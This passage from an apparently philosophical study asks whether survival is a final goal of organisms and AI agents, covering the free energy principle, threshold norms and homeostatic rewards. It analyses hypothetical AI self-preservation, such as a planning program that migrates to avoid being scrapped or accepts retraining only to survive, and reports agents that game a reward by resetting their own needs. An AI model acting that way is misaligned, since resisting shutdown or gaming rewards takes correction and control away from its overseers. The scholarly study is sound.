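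The AlphaGo example shows why this matters for the argument about resources. "It wants to win at go" predicts the network's moves on the board very well. It does not follow that the network would try to obtain a faster computer, even though one might help a go player win. The network can only make go moves, and it does not compare possible futures when choosing them. The argument about resource-seeking predicts what a system would do in unfamiliar circumstances, and a goal that summarises the system's behaviour in familiar ones may not predict that.

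### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that seems to derive something like a survival goal from the mere fact that a system persists. It is a good test case because it applies to living things in general and is stated in terms of optimisation.

The starting point is that an organism stays within a small part of the range of states it could be in. A cell spends most of its life within narrow limits of temperature and acidity, and it would be very improbable to find one outside them. Let d be what the system senses and M a model of how probable each sensory state is for a system of its kind. The surprise of d is

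surprise = −log p(d | M).

A state with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. A system that stays within its usual limits therefore keeps its average surprise low, so one can describe systems that persist as minimising surprise.

Calculating surprise exactly is usually impractical, because a system would have to add up the probabilities of all the environmental causes that could have produced what it senses. Friston therefore uses free energy, a quantity that is easier to calculate and never lower than surprise. A system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. It can lower its free energy by adjusting its internal states to account for what it senses, or by acting so that it senses something more probable.

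Friston illustrates the second option with an imaginary snowflake that has wings. An ordinary snowflake drifts until it reaches warm air and melts. The winged one flies to a height where the air is cold, so it keeps sensing the temperatures usual for snowflakes and continues to exist.

In *First principles in the life sciences*, Colombo and Wright (2018) reconstruct the argument for the free energy principle, which concludes that any system that minimises its free energy will keep itself intact. Friston often makes the reverse claim, that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist". Only the reverse claim would tie a goal to existence, and it doesn't follow from the steps Colombo and Wright list. In those steps, minimising free energy is one sufficient way of keeping surprise low, so a system might keep surprise low in some other way.

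The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defends the principle as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. On his account, such a system exists by staying in the states its own model predicts. If he is right, a standard by which its perceptions and actions can be right or wrong is built into its existence, and nobody outside it has to label them.

This is close to the position of Barandiaran and Egbert, whose simulated cell has a norm because of its own metabolism. But the norm does not come from the mathematics alone. A marble in a bowl also has an expected state, and it returns there after a knock. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), which defends the principle, accepts that it also applies to pendulums and to Watt governors, the spinning weights that regulate the speed of a steam engine. One can describe two pendulums that fall into step as inferring each other's hidden states.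 If Hohwy's norm belongs to cells but not to pendulums, it must come from what is special about self-organisation, and the formula is at most a way to measure it.

Colombo and Wright doubt that the free energy principle explains how organisms stay alive. One worry is that it confuses a model with the thing modelled. They quote the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who point out that aerodynamics helps to explain why birds can fly, though birds know nothing about it. Biologists may likewise need free energy to calculate what an organism should do, while the organism itself follows a few simple rules. A system may then look as if it were seeking evidence of its own existence when it is not.

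The principle also leaves out the mechanism. Some of its defenders supply one from predictive coding, a theory in which higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels and correct themselves when they are wrong. Colombo and Wright reply that bacteria and plants could not work this way, since they have no neurons. And even if predictive coding explained what brains do, the explanation would come from that theory, not from the principle.

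Defining adaptive behaviour as unsurprising behaviour is also a problem because unusual states are not always dangerous. Colombo and Wright borrow the example of a wolf that comes across far more deer than usual. If the wolf aimed only to stay in its usual condition, it would eat no more than usual. They also report an objection from biologists who deny that living things have a fixed set of states to return to. This objection bears on what has to persist for an organism to survive.

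Friston and his colleagues accept some of this. They have compared the free energy principle to the tautology that organisms are here because they are fit, and fit because they are here, and called it "not a mechanism or magic recipe for life". Colombo and Wright, however, deny that the principle is a truism, and think it may state a constraint that any explanation of self-maintenance has to respect. But such a constraint describes everything that persists, so we cannot use it to identify which of those things are pursuing persistence.

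*The Problem of Meaning* tries to draw that line within the theory. Systems like the pendulums engage in "mere" active inference, because they cannot actively change their relation to their surroundings. Others engage in "adaptive" active inference, selecting actions that minimise their expected future free energy. The paper's example is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food this way. Critics reply that the mathematics holds only for systems that influence their surroundings in the same way as their surroundings influence them, whereas an agent regulates that interaction.

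Even if the critics are wrong, the stronger version supports much of the decision theorists' position. A simulated bacterium that picks actions by their expected free energy is scoring futures, as the planning program does. The simulation cannot show that a real bacterium does this, because a real one could swim the same way by responding only to whether food has just increased. So either the free energy principle covers pendulums and attributes no real goal, or it covers only systems that evaluate their futures, and someone still has to find out which systems those are.

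### An attempt to detect the goal

In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) tried to determine from the outside whether an agent values survival for its own sake. He built two types of agent in a 10-by-10 grid containing a goal cell and a trap that shuts the agent down. Type A agents maximise the expected discounted number of steps they are alive. Type B agents maximise expected discounted reward, which they can collect only while alive. Survival is therefore a final goal for type A and an instrumental goal for type B.

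Altman recorded 100 steps of each agent's behaviour, with seven measurements per step, including its position, action, reward and whether it was still alive. He fed these records to a quantum Boltzmann machine, an algorithm that uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on ordinary computers. It encodes each record in eight hidden units. Altman split these into two halves and calculated the entropy of one half. He expected it to be higher for type A, because he thought a final goal would be spread through the whole encoding, while an instrumental one would be easier to separate from the rest.

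In the first phase, the test classified every agent correctly, with an average entropy gap of 0.381 between the two types. The entropy also tended to rise when Altman gradually increased the weight that an agent placed on survival. Other results were much weaker:

- The test wrongly classified 40 per cent of the high-entropy controls as type A. These were agents designed to produce high entropy without having survival as a final goal.
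- It wrongly classified between 40 and 75 per cent of agents that mimicked type A.
- In an experiment on grid size, the gap fell from 0.863 on the 10-by-10 grid to 0.0025 on a 50-by-50 grid.
- In a new environment, a one-dimensional corridor, the gap was slightly negative.

The first phase had only 30 records for each type of agent, and a later run with nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577. Altman says the method is not ready for use outside the laboratory.

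His interpretation of the successful result is also doubtful for two reasons. First, he presents the method as revealing more than behaviour does, because agents with survival as a final goal can behave the same way as agents with survival as an instrumental goal. But the encoding is computed from a record of behaviour, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores. Second, if the test can separate the two types, they must have behaved differently, and a simple count of visits to the goal cell might have separated them too.

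The other reason is the formula for the hidden units. Altman takes high entropy as a sign that the two halves are tightly coupled, but in his formula each hidden unit depends on the recorded behaviour and on no other hidden unit. The two halves are therefore statistically independent for any given input, and the entropy of one half measures only how uncertain the states of its own units are. That entropy may still differ between the two types of agent, but it can't measure how deeply a goal is embedded in an agent.

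Even a perfect version of this test would not settle whether self-maintenance is a goal. Both types of agent choose actions by the total they expect and differ only in what they add up, so the test compares one represented objective with another. It includes no self-maintaining system without a represented objective, such as Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, and it is unclear how the test would classify one. Such a system might well get the same score as type A, because it too would spend its time staying alive.

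### Novel threats and tempting offers

A better test would vary the risk of death and the prize for accepting it separately, because a survival maximiser should treat them differently. Suppose an experimenter offers a system a safe option and a risky one, and changes the size of the prize while holding the risk fixed. A survival maximiser refuses the risky option however large the prize, while an agent that needs survival only as a means, like the coffee robot, accepts once the prize is large enough. A cell that swims towards sugar may also "accept", but for a different reason, which the experimenter can uncover by holding the sugar fixed and changing the risk. If the cell can't sense the change, it behaves the same way even when the risk goes from zero to certain death.

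Novel threats are another test. Suppose the planning program reads in a maintenance schedule that its server will be scrapped in March. It has never faced this threat before, and nothing has gone wrong yet, but if its objective is to survive and it understands the schedule, it will look for a plan to move to another server. The equivalent test for a bacterium would be a harmless dye that always appears an hour before a lethal poison its ancestors never encountered.

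| | Does a larger prize change its choice? | Does a higher risk alone change its choice? | Does it act on news of a novel threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival maximiser | no | yes, if it knows of the risk | yes |
| Agent for which survival is a means | yes | yes, if it knows of the risk | yes, if it still needs to survive |
| Self-maintaining cell | only through what it senses | only through what it senses | no |

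These tests can misidentify an agent's goal. A reward-seeking agent that has faked its own maximum reward, like the one Ring and Orseau describe, has nothing left to gain, so it would turn down every offer just as a survival maximiser does. A program that ignores the schedule may lack the goal of surviving, or it may have it but not understand the schedule, so the experimenter would first have to check that it uses such schedules for other purposes.

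An agent can also pass a behavioural test for a survival goal without having that goal. A rat that eats something unfamiliar and falls ill hours later will usually avoid that flavour from then on. This protects it even from poisons that no rat has met before, but it requires only a link between flavour and sickness, not a representation of death. To tell such a rat from a survival maximiser, an experimenter would need a danger that causes no sickness and kills on the first encounter, so that the rat could avoid it only by predicting its effects.

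## Whether persistence is a threshold or a quantity to maximise

An agent can have its own survival as its only final goal without trying to maximise it, if its norm of persistence is a threshold. An agent either meets a threshold norm or fails it, and no way of meeting it is better than another. A survival maximiser choosing between a 99 per cent and a 99.5 per cent chance of lasting the year takes the higher chance. An agent with a threshold norm might regard both as good enough, or might ignore such odds as long as nothing is wrong with it now.

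### Norms that only forbid

Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued for a threshold in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They held that an organism must avoid whatever is incompatible with survival and reproduction but that anything else is allowed, and they rejected the idea that evolution fits each organism to its surroundings as well as possible. The norm they describe is proscriptive, meaning that it only forbids, whereas a prescriptive norm favours a particular course. A speed limit of 70 is proscriptive, since drivers at 40 and at 60 comply equally well.

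In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds that enactive theorists' most precise definitions of normativity are still purely proscriptive. Under these definitions, a state is bad if it departs from viability, but "there are no differences of value" among the many viable states.

Barandiaran and Egbert give the fundamental norm as "do not cross the boundary", but by a norm that only forbids leaving the viable region, two viable cells are doing equally well even if one is safer. In their simulation, with food steady at 1.4, a cell stays alive if its concentration of working chemicals is above about 1.76, so cells at 2 and 7 are both viable. If the food then falls to 1.2, the same equation gives a threshold of about 2.37. The cell at 2 now declines and will die unless the food recovers, while the cell at 7 settles at about 5.6 and lives.

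Di Paolo's adaptivity, the capacity to counteract movement towards the boundary of viability, makes some living states worse than others, but only near that boundary. Barrett points out that, by Di Paolo's definition, nothing an organism does in the value-neutral interior of the viable region seems to count as behaviour. A well-fed otter sliding down a muddy bank would then not be behaving, which is hard to accept.

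Barrett also doubts that a proscriptive norm can account for growth. On his reading of Di Paolo, a self-maintaining system aims only to restore itself after a disturbance, never to create a new version of itself, though the restored system may happen to work better than the old one. Barrett calls this "just proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". He doubts that such a norm can account for enjoyment or creativity either, because people experience some states as better than others even when none of them threatens their lives.

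Yet he thinks that enactive theorists cannot easily add prescriptive norms, because these seem to conflict with autonomy. The difficulty is presumably where such a norm would come from. If an organism's norms are just the conditions for its continued existence, they cannot favour one viable state over another, since both satisfy those conditions.

Barrett's doubts are good evidence that animals have norms besides persistence. They are weaker evidence about what persistence itself requires, because an agent whose only norm is persistence has no reason to grow or enjoy itself unless doing so helps it last. The two cells are a harder problem for the proscriptive view, because the norm concerns only continued existence, and the cell at 7 is better placed to continue existing.

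### Whether a single number can represent persistence

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use the threshold idea to argue against the decision-theoretic view. They accept that self-persistence, by which they mean surviving long enough to replicate, is the "terminal goal" of a biological agent. But they claim that no scalar (single-number) reward can represent this goal.

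The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to increase a reward. According to this hypothesis, having any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that adding the same step before two different histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step and is never more than 1. A discount factor of 0.9 satisfies this axiom because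 it shrinks every later difference by a tenth.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) had already pointed out that these axioms exclude some goals, such as those that involve incomparable values. Hamidi and Deacon argue that self-persistence is one of the excluded goals because it violates completeness. Evolution produces organisms that live in different ways, and in Hamidi and Deacon's view there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is better. They also cite the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that organisms "satisfice", or do well enough, and do not in general optimise. Some evolutionary algorithms similarly keep every candidate that passes a minimal test, such as every simulated robot that gets out of its maze, and do not rank the ones that pass. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that self-persistence is a satisficing criterion that "admits no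 complete preference ordering".

But a satisficing criterion can be complete. An agent that ranks every outcome in which it is alive above every outcome in which it is dead, and is indifferent within each group, can compare any two outcomes. Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish indifference, which completeness allows, from the lack of any preference, which violates it. Someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana is indifferent, while someone who can't rank justice and mercy, even as equals, lacks a preference.

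A scalar reward can also represent a goal of survival directly. Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of −1 at the step when it dies and 0 at every other step. The agent's expected total reward is then the negative of its probability of dying before the horizon, so a 3 per cent chance of dying gives −0.03. An agent that maximises this reward therefore maximises its probability of survival.

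Completeness fails only if a single agent faces ways of living that it cannot compare. Grass and grasshoppers are not an example, because neither can become the other. Hamidi and Deacon describe a fact about the products of evolution, but they also say that evolution has no purposes and is not an agent, so it has no preferences that could be incomplete.

Philosophers often test for incomparability by slightly improving one of the options. If a person is indifferent between two careers, an extra £100 a year in one should make them prefer it, but if the careers are incomparable, the money may make no difference. Suppose an agent that values only persistence has an 80 per cent chance of surviving in a forest and the same chance on a coast. If raising the coast's figure to 81 per cent makes it choose the coast, it was indifferent before. If the agent has a pure threshold norm, the extra point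 may not change its choice, because the point is no improvement by its standard. Neither result is a sign of incomparability. Incomparability might be more plausible for an agent that could continue in two very different forms and could not say which would be more truly itself.

### A forager with a limit on risk

Hamidi and Deacon's second argument concerns the instrumental goals that serve persistence, such as keeping warm and finding food. They concede that the reward hypothesis can handle many such goals, because a formula can combine them into one number. They object instead that bodily variables have lethal limits, so an organism treats each one as a constraint to satisfy rather than a quantity to increase. Their example is a forager that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a "survival budget".

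Suppose the forager wants as much food as possible on average, provided that its expected risk of death is at most 5 per cent. It prefers any plan within this limit to any plan that exceeds it. A risky trip, R, brings 10 units of food and an 8 per cent risk, while a safe trip, S, brings 2 units and no risk. R exceeds the limit, so the forager prefers S. Tossing a coin to choose between R and S gives an average of 6 units and a 4 per cent risk. The coin toss is within the limit and brings more food on average than S, so the forager prefers it to S.

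These preferences violate independence. The coin toss is an even mixture of R and S, and S is an even mixture of S and S. The two mixtures differ only in one half, which is R in the coin toss and S in the other mixture. Since the forager prefers S to R, independence requires it to prefer S to the coin toss, but it prefers the coin toss.

Continuity fails too. The forager's best plan is to take the risky trip with probability 5/8, which brings 7 units of food at a risk of exactly 5 per cent. It prefers this plan to S, and S to R, so continuity requires some mixture of the best plan and R to be as good as S. But adding any chance of R raises the risk above 5 per cent, which makes the mixture worse than S. A 1 per cent chance, for example, raises it to 5.03 per cent. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

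No scalar reward can make the 5/8 plan better than both always taking the safe trip and always taking the risky one. The value of a mixed plan is a weighted average of the values of the two trips, so it can't be higher than the larger of them. A designer could set a penalty for risk that makes both trips worth the same, but then every plan is equally good, including always taking the risky trip.

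If the coin selects the risky trip, the forager then faces a risk of 8 per cent, which is above its limit. If it applied the limit again, it would take the safe trip instead. So it can follow its preferred plan only if it stops applying the limit after the toss, or keeps calculating its risk as it stood before the toss. Some animals may still forage this way, but this problem makes the norm unlikely for a creature that can change its mind on the way.

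More importantly, the forager is not a persistence-only agent, because it also wants food for its own sake. If it ranked the options only by its chance of survival, S would come first with 100 per cent, the coin toss second with 96 and R last with 92. This ranking satisfies independence, as does any ranking of lotteries between life and death by the chance of survival.

Independence still fails if we remove the food but keep the limit. Imagine an agent that cares only that its chance of survival is at least 95 per cent. It prefers S to R but is indifferent between S and the coin toss, whereas independence requires it to prefer S. Its ranking is complete and persistence is its only norm, but its preferences can't be represented as maximising the expected value of any scalar reward. So Hamidi and Deacon's conclusion is true of one kind of persistence-only agent, but only if the threshold applies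 to the probability of survival. The reason is that the agent's preferences violate independence, not completeness.

### Rewards for returning to a set point

An animal's body temperature has lethal limits, but it also has a normal value to which the body returns. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on this fact. They describe the animal's internal state as a point whose coordinates are variables such as glucose and temperature. The set point is the ideal state, the drive is the distance between the present state and the set point, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

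reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose an animal's set point for water is 50 units and it has 20, so its drive, the distance from the set point, is 30. Drinking 10 units reduces the drive to 20 and earns a reward of 10. If the animal already has 50 units, drinking 10 more raises the drive from 0 to 10 and earns −10. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that the same nutrient can therefore be good for a hungry animal and bad for an overfed one. Keramati and Gutkin also allow the drive to rise more steeply than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, drinking from 20 units to 30 earns 900 − 400 = 500, while drinking from 40 to 50 earns only 100.

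Unlike a proscriptive norm, the set point gives the agent a reason to prefer one viable state to another. It also limits the total reward. If the drive goes from 30 to 20, up to 25 and then down to 0, the rewards are 10, −5 and 25, which add up to 30. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is always the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Since the drive cannot fall below zero, the total cannot exceed the starting drive.

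Because of this cancellation, an animal whose drive goes from 30 to 60, then to 90 and finally to 0 also earns a total of 30, even if it nearly dies on the way. Keramati and Gutkin therefore argue that the agent has to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight from 30 to 0 earns 30, while the dangerous route earns −30 − 27 + 72.9 = 15.9. They prove that with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations from the set point.

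Such an agent can act before anything is wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had already begun to compensate. An agent that responded only when it came close to a lethal limit would not compensate in advance.

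A homeostatic reinforcement learning agent maximises its closeness to a set point, which can differ from maximising its chance of survival. If the model leaves out predators, a thirsty antelope reduces its drive by drinking from a river full of crocodiles. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the properties of the drive are compatible with curves relating an animal's state to its probability of survival. If the drive followed such a curve exactly and covered every threat, minimising the drive might come close to maximising survival, but it may not if the model includes only thirst and temperature.

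### When an agent can reset its own needs

Some AI researchers have proposed bounded rewards as safer targets, because an agent that can earn only a limited amount has less reason to take extreme actions. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether limiting a homeostatic reward also protects it from exploitation. Agents in a small grid world learned to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, for a task reward of up to 1. They also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and an agent could therefore earn no more than 0.75 from its needs.

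In half of the runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Without this action, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, and with it, 2 of 80 did. In a second task, which involved a locked door and a ball, all 20 agents learned without the action and none of the 20 learned with it.

The satisfaction signal was useful as long as the agents could not reset it, as a comparison of six versions of the first task shows:

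| Reward | Agents that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

The agents gave up the task even though resetting their needs alone earned less than also reaching the goal. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked after the experiments, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, made up of at least 93 per cent of the reward available from their needs and almost none of the task reward.

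The agents' choices stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly, they used the reset less often than a purely random agent would, so they had not simply become addicted to it. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Metoyer's cautious summary is that the agents failed to learn the task. Once needs are near zero, picking up a key or opening a door brings almost no reward, which probably contributed to the failure because those small rewards would have led the agent to the goal. This does not explain why the agents did worse than those with no needs at all.

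Nothing in the grid world could die, so the experiment does not show how an agent whose only goal is to persist would behave. It does show that limiting the reward does not limit what can go wrong. The same could happen to an agent whose designer defined survival as keeping a set of internal variables near their set points. If the agent could change the readings directly, it could keep them near those points while its battery ran down, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent fakes its reward.

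### Three norms of persistence

Suppose an agent in good condition has to choose where to spend the winter. Its chance of living until spring is 90 per cent on a ridge, 96 per cent in a barn and 99 per cent in a cave. Three agents that care only about persisting could treat these options differently:

| Norm | Ridge (90%) | Barn (96%) | Cave (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in a viable state now | allowed | allowed | allowed |
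| Keep the chance of survival at 95% or more | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Make the chance of survival as high as possible | rejected | rejected | chosen |

The first agent will act if it starts to freeze, but until then it has no reason to leave the ridge. The second leaves the ridge but has no preference between the barn and the cave. Only the third is a survival maximiser. This difference between the agents also affects how much each has reason to acquire.

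Setting a minimum probability of survival means choosing a figure and a period, and neither choice follows from the idea of persistence. Nothing about persisting favours 95 per cent over 99. The period matters because an agent that accepts a 5 per cent risk every year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, whereas one that accepts 5 per cent over the whole 20 years can take a risk of only about 0.26 per cent a year. A minimum also gives the agent no way to choose between options that fall below it. If the barn and the cave are full, the agent must choose between the ridge and a frozen lake with a 10 per cent chance of survival. Both fall below the minimum, so it has no preference between them. A designer could add a rule that the agent should then take the better chance, but that would make it a maximiser whenever it was in serious danger.

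Decision theorists have an argument for the third norm. If an agent judges outcomes only by whether it persists, and its preferences between uncertain options obey independence, it must prefer the option that gives it the highest probability of persisting. Independence also rules out the second norm. But this argument assumes that the agent has preferences between uncertain options. A cell that responds only to its present state may have none, so it can follow the first norm without breaking any axiom.

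Theorists of self-production can derive the first norm from an organism's metabolism, which determines where the boundary of viability lies but not what risk of crossing it is acceptable. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the chemistry determines the point below which a cell will die if its food supply stays the same, but not whether a 4 per cent chance of falling below that point is too high. Knowing that an agent's only norm is to persist is therefore not enough to predict whether it would leave the barn for the cave.

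## What has to continue for the agent to survive

An agent that scores existing as 1 and not existing as 0 needs a rule for deciding which outcomes count as existing. So does an agent that only wants its chance of survival to stay above 95 per cent.

Suppose the planning program runs on an ageing server, where it has a 70 per cent chance of still running in a year. It can move to a safer data centre, but a technician will then delete the original. An exact copy would have a 95 per cent chance of running in a year. A copy with one small improvement, the repair of a fault that sometimes crashes the program, would have a 97 per cent chance. The program could also hand over its memories and commitments to a redesigned program that works quite differently and has a 99 per cent chance. Its chance of survival depends on what has to continue:

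| What has to continue | Stay | Exact copy | Improved copy | Redesigned program | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same matter | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Stay |
| The same code | 70% | 95% | 0% | 0% | Exact copy |
| The same organisation | 70% | 95% | 97% | 0% | Improved copy |
| A suitable successor | 70% | 95% | 97% | 99% | Redesigned program |

Four survival maximisers with the same information would make four different choices. If the only options were staying or the improved copy, two would stay and two would accept deletion.

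A little evidence suggests that a system's idea of itself affects such choices. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hao and Ho trained language models to think of themselves in different ways. The models then gave different answers when asked to choose whether to be modified or copied. A model's stated choice may differ from what it would do.

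### Code and matter

Ring and Orseau's survival agent survives only as long as its code stays the same, so even a bug fix counts as its death. It can still learn, because its record of past observations is an input to its code, not part of it. But many AI systems learn by changing their weights, the stored numbers that determine their behaviour. If weights count as code, such a system dies whenever it learns a fact this way, even though it could save the same fact to a file and survive.

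Death is also reversible by this criterion, because Ring and Orseau give the agent a point for every step at which its code is intact. Suppose the agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects its server to fail after 60. A cleverer program could replace it for the first 10 steps, secure the server, and then restore the original code. The agent would score 90 instead of 60, so it would accept this temporary replacement even though it counts those 10 steps as non-existence.

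The matter criterion does not suit organisms, though it might suit a stone. In *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) cites estimates that one slime mould replaces its entire cell membrane every four to ten minutes, and that a human body replaces about 0.2 per cent of its cellular mass every day. A cell has to keep replacing its parts to survive, unlike a car, which can survive having its wheels replaced but does not need it. To keep its present molecules, an organism would have to stop its metabolism, and it would die.

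### Organisation and successors

Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's organisation from the particular components that realise it. If the organisation is what has to continue, an agent can survive the replacement of every part, as long as the relations between the parts stay the same. Repairing the fault in the planning program preserves its organisation, because the program still draws up plans, scores them and carries out the best one in the same way. Whether the redesigned program has the same organisation depends on how finely one describes it. If "a program that scores plans" is a detailed enough description, the redesigned program may have the same organisation too.

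Having the same organisation can't be enough for survival, though. Two bacteria of the same strain have the same organisation, but if one dies, it doesn't live on in the other. One could also require that a single continuous process carry the organisation. The copy in the new data centre would then be the program's offspring, and the program would do better to stay where it is. This condition also makes it unclear whether an organism can survive a pause. Nave describes Alaskan wood frogs that spend up to seven months frozen solid, and quotes a researcher who considers them essentially dead in that state. Freezing is fatal if survival requires continuous activity, but it might be the safest thing an agent could do if an intact structure is enough.

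The successor criterion does not require the same organisation, but it still needs a definition of a suitable successor. For Yoshizawa and Kanai, two systems realise the same self to the degree that their memories, beliefs and goals are similar and play similar roles in guiding what they do. A new program does not qualify if it receives only a description of the old one's character, or if it keeps the old memories in a file it never uses. It does not matter how the successor got its memories, so a stranger could write a suitable one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), by contrast, requires a traceable line of descent and the authority to continue, so a stolen backup with all the right memories is not the agent by its standard.

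Copying also raises the question of whether an agent can have several successors. Suppose two copies each have a 95 per cent chance of running a year from now, independently of each other. The chance that at least one is running is 99.75 per cent, but the chance that exactly one is running is only 9.5 per cent. An agent that must have a single successor would therefore want one copy deleted, while an agent that needs at least one would want to keep both. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* avoids the problem by authorising only one copy to resume as the agent's continuation.

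An agent that needs only one successor to be running loses little when the technician deletes the original. If the original stayed on the old server alongside the improved copy, the chance that at least one was running in a year would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.03, or about 99.1 per cent. Deleting the original lowers this to 97 per cent. The agent has a reason to object to the deletion, but only as much as it would to losing any other backup.

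### Survival by degrees

*How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an AI agent that gradually receives new weights, instructions and conversations, and asks when the original ceases to exist. Psychological continuity does not settle how much change the agent can survive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can be stronger or weaker. If survival is a matter of degree, a utility function with only two values, one for surviving and one for not surviving, cannot represent partial survival.

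One can keep the two values by choosing a cut-off. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) allows for something like this, since it treats identity as a continuous spectrum but still applies a yes-or-no label, survived or died, at any point along it. But a cut-off causes problems for choices near it. If a successor counts only when it is at least 75 per cent like the original, the agent would prefer a 1 per cent chance of a successor that is 75 per cent alike to a 99 per cent chance of one that is 74 per cent alike, because it scores the first option at 0.01 and the second at 0.

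Using the degree of similarity as the utility avoids this. The options then score 0.0075 and about 0.73, and the agent chooses the near-certain successor. But its expected utility is no longer its probability of survival, and it will accept a lower chance of lasting in exchange for a closer resemblance. It also matters whether the successor is compared with the original agent or with the version just before it. If an agent keeps 95 per cent of its similarity each year, its similarity to the original falls below half after 14 years, although each year's version closely resembles the previous one.

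### When a survival maximiser protects its goals

Omohundro's chess robot resists any change to its goals because a robot with different goals would play less chess. A survival maximiser lacks this reason, because its utility function counts the futures in which the agent exists, whether or not the agent still values existing.

Suppose someone offers to retrain the planning program to care only about chess. As a chess player, it would take more risks, and its chance of still running in a year would fall from 97 per cent to 90, so it would refuse. Now suppose its operators intend to shut down most programs that put their own survival first, so that its chance of still running in a year is only 20 per cent if it keeps its present goal. It would accept the retraining and give up its only final goal, because doing so makes survival more likely.

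This assumes that the chess player would still be the same agent after retraining. If survival requires either unchanged code or a successor with the same goals, retraining counts as death and the chess player resists it. A survival maximiser therefore protects its goals only if changing them would endanger it or would itself count as death.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument and concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. The planning program does both but still abandons its goal, because a survival goal can endorse its own replacement. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case in their later literature review, which lists the further assumption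 that the reward function must not itself endorse the modification.

What has to continue for an agent to survive matters when testing AI systems for self-preservation. *SurvAIval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, defines self-preservation as preventing, delaying or reversing one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and so continuing to pursue one's goal. This definition suits an agent with a goal beyond survival, since any of the four could stop it from achieving that goal. An agent whose only goal is to survive might resist shutdown but welcome replacement.

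### Organisms that persist by changing

Defenders of the free energy principle, which describes living things as avoiding surprising states, seem to offer a criterion of survival that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) identifies an organism's characteristic states with a steady probability distribution, which gives the chance of finding the organism in each state at a random time. On this view, an organism stays alive as long as it continues to conform to that distribution.

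Nave, in *A Drive to Survive*, argues that defining survival as staying in one's usual states fits any stable inanimate system but misses the instability of living ones. Organisms often leave their usual states permanently and survive. Caterpillars become butterflies, some 500 species of fish can change sex, and solitary grasshoppers turn into swarming locusts with different bodies. By that definition, many animals would die in the middle of their lives.

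One could reply that the distribution belongs to the species. A single *E. coli* bacterium that has always lived on glucose may suddenly switch to lactose, but the proportion of all *E. coli* using lactose might stay constant. In her thesis, Nave objects that defenders can't simply choose whichever scale makes the principle true. For humans, the distribution would also have to cover so many ways of living that we could learn almost nothing from it about one person, who could never live long enough to sample them all.

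Nave's deeper objection is that an organism's possible states change. When her great-grandmother was a baby, nobody could be found several miles above the Atlantic, but by 1990 many people could. Similarly, *E. coli* may have acquired one of its lactose genes from another organism. An engineer can predict the effect of lengthening a pendulum's string, whereas the effect of a new gene depends on the bacterium's other genes and its surroundings. She concludes that no fixed set of states or equations defines an organism's survival.

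The best reply is to define survival over histories instead of states. A life that runs from caterpillar to chrysalis to butterfly is one typical history, even though no single distribution of states holds throughout it. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston and colleagues restated their principle this way, using the probabilities of whole paths without assuming a steady state. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) likewise describes a system as taking its least surprising path.

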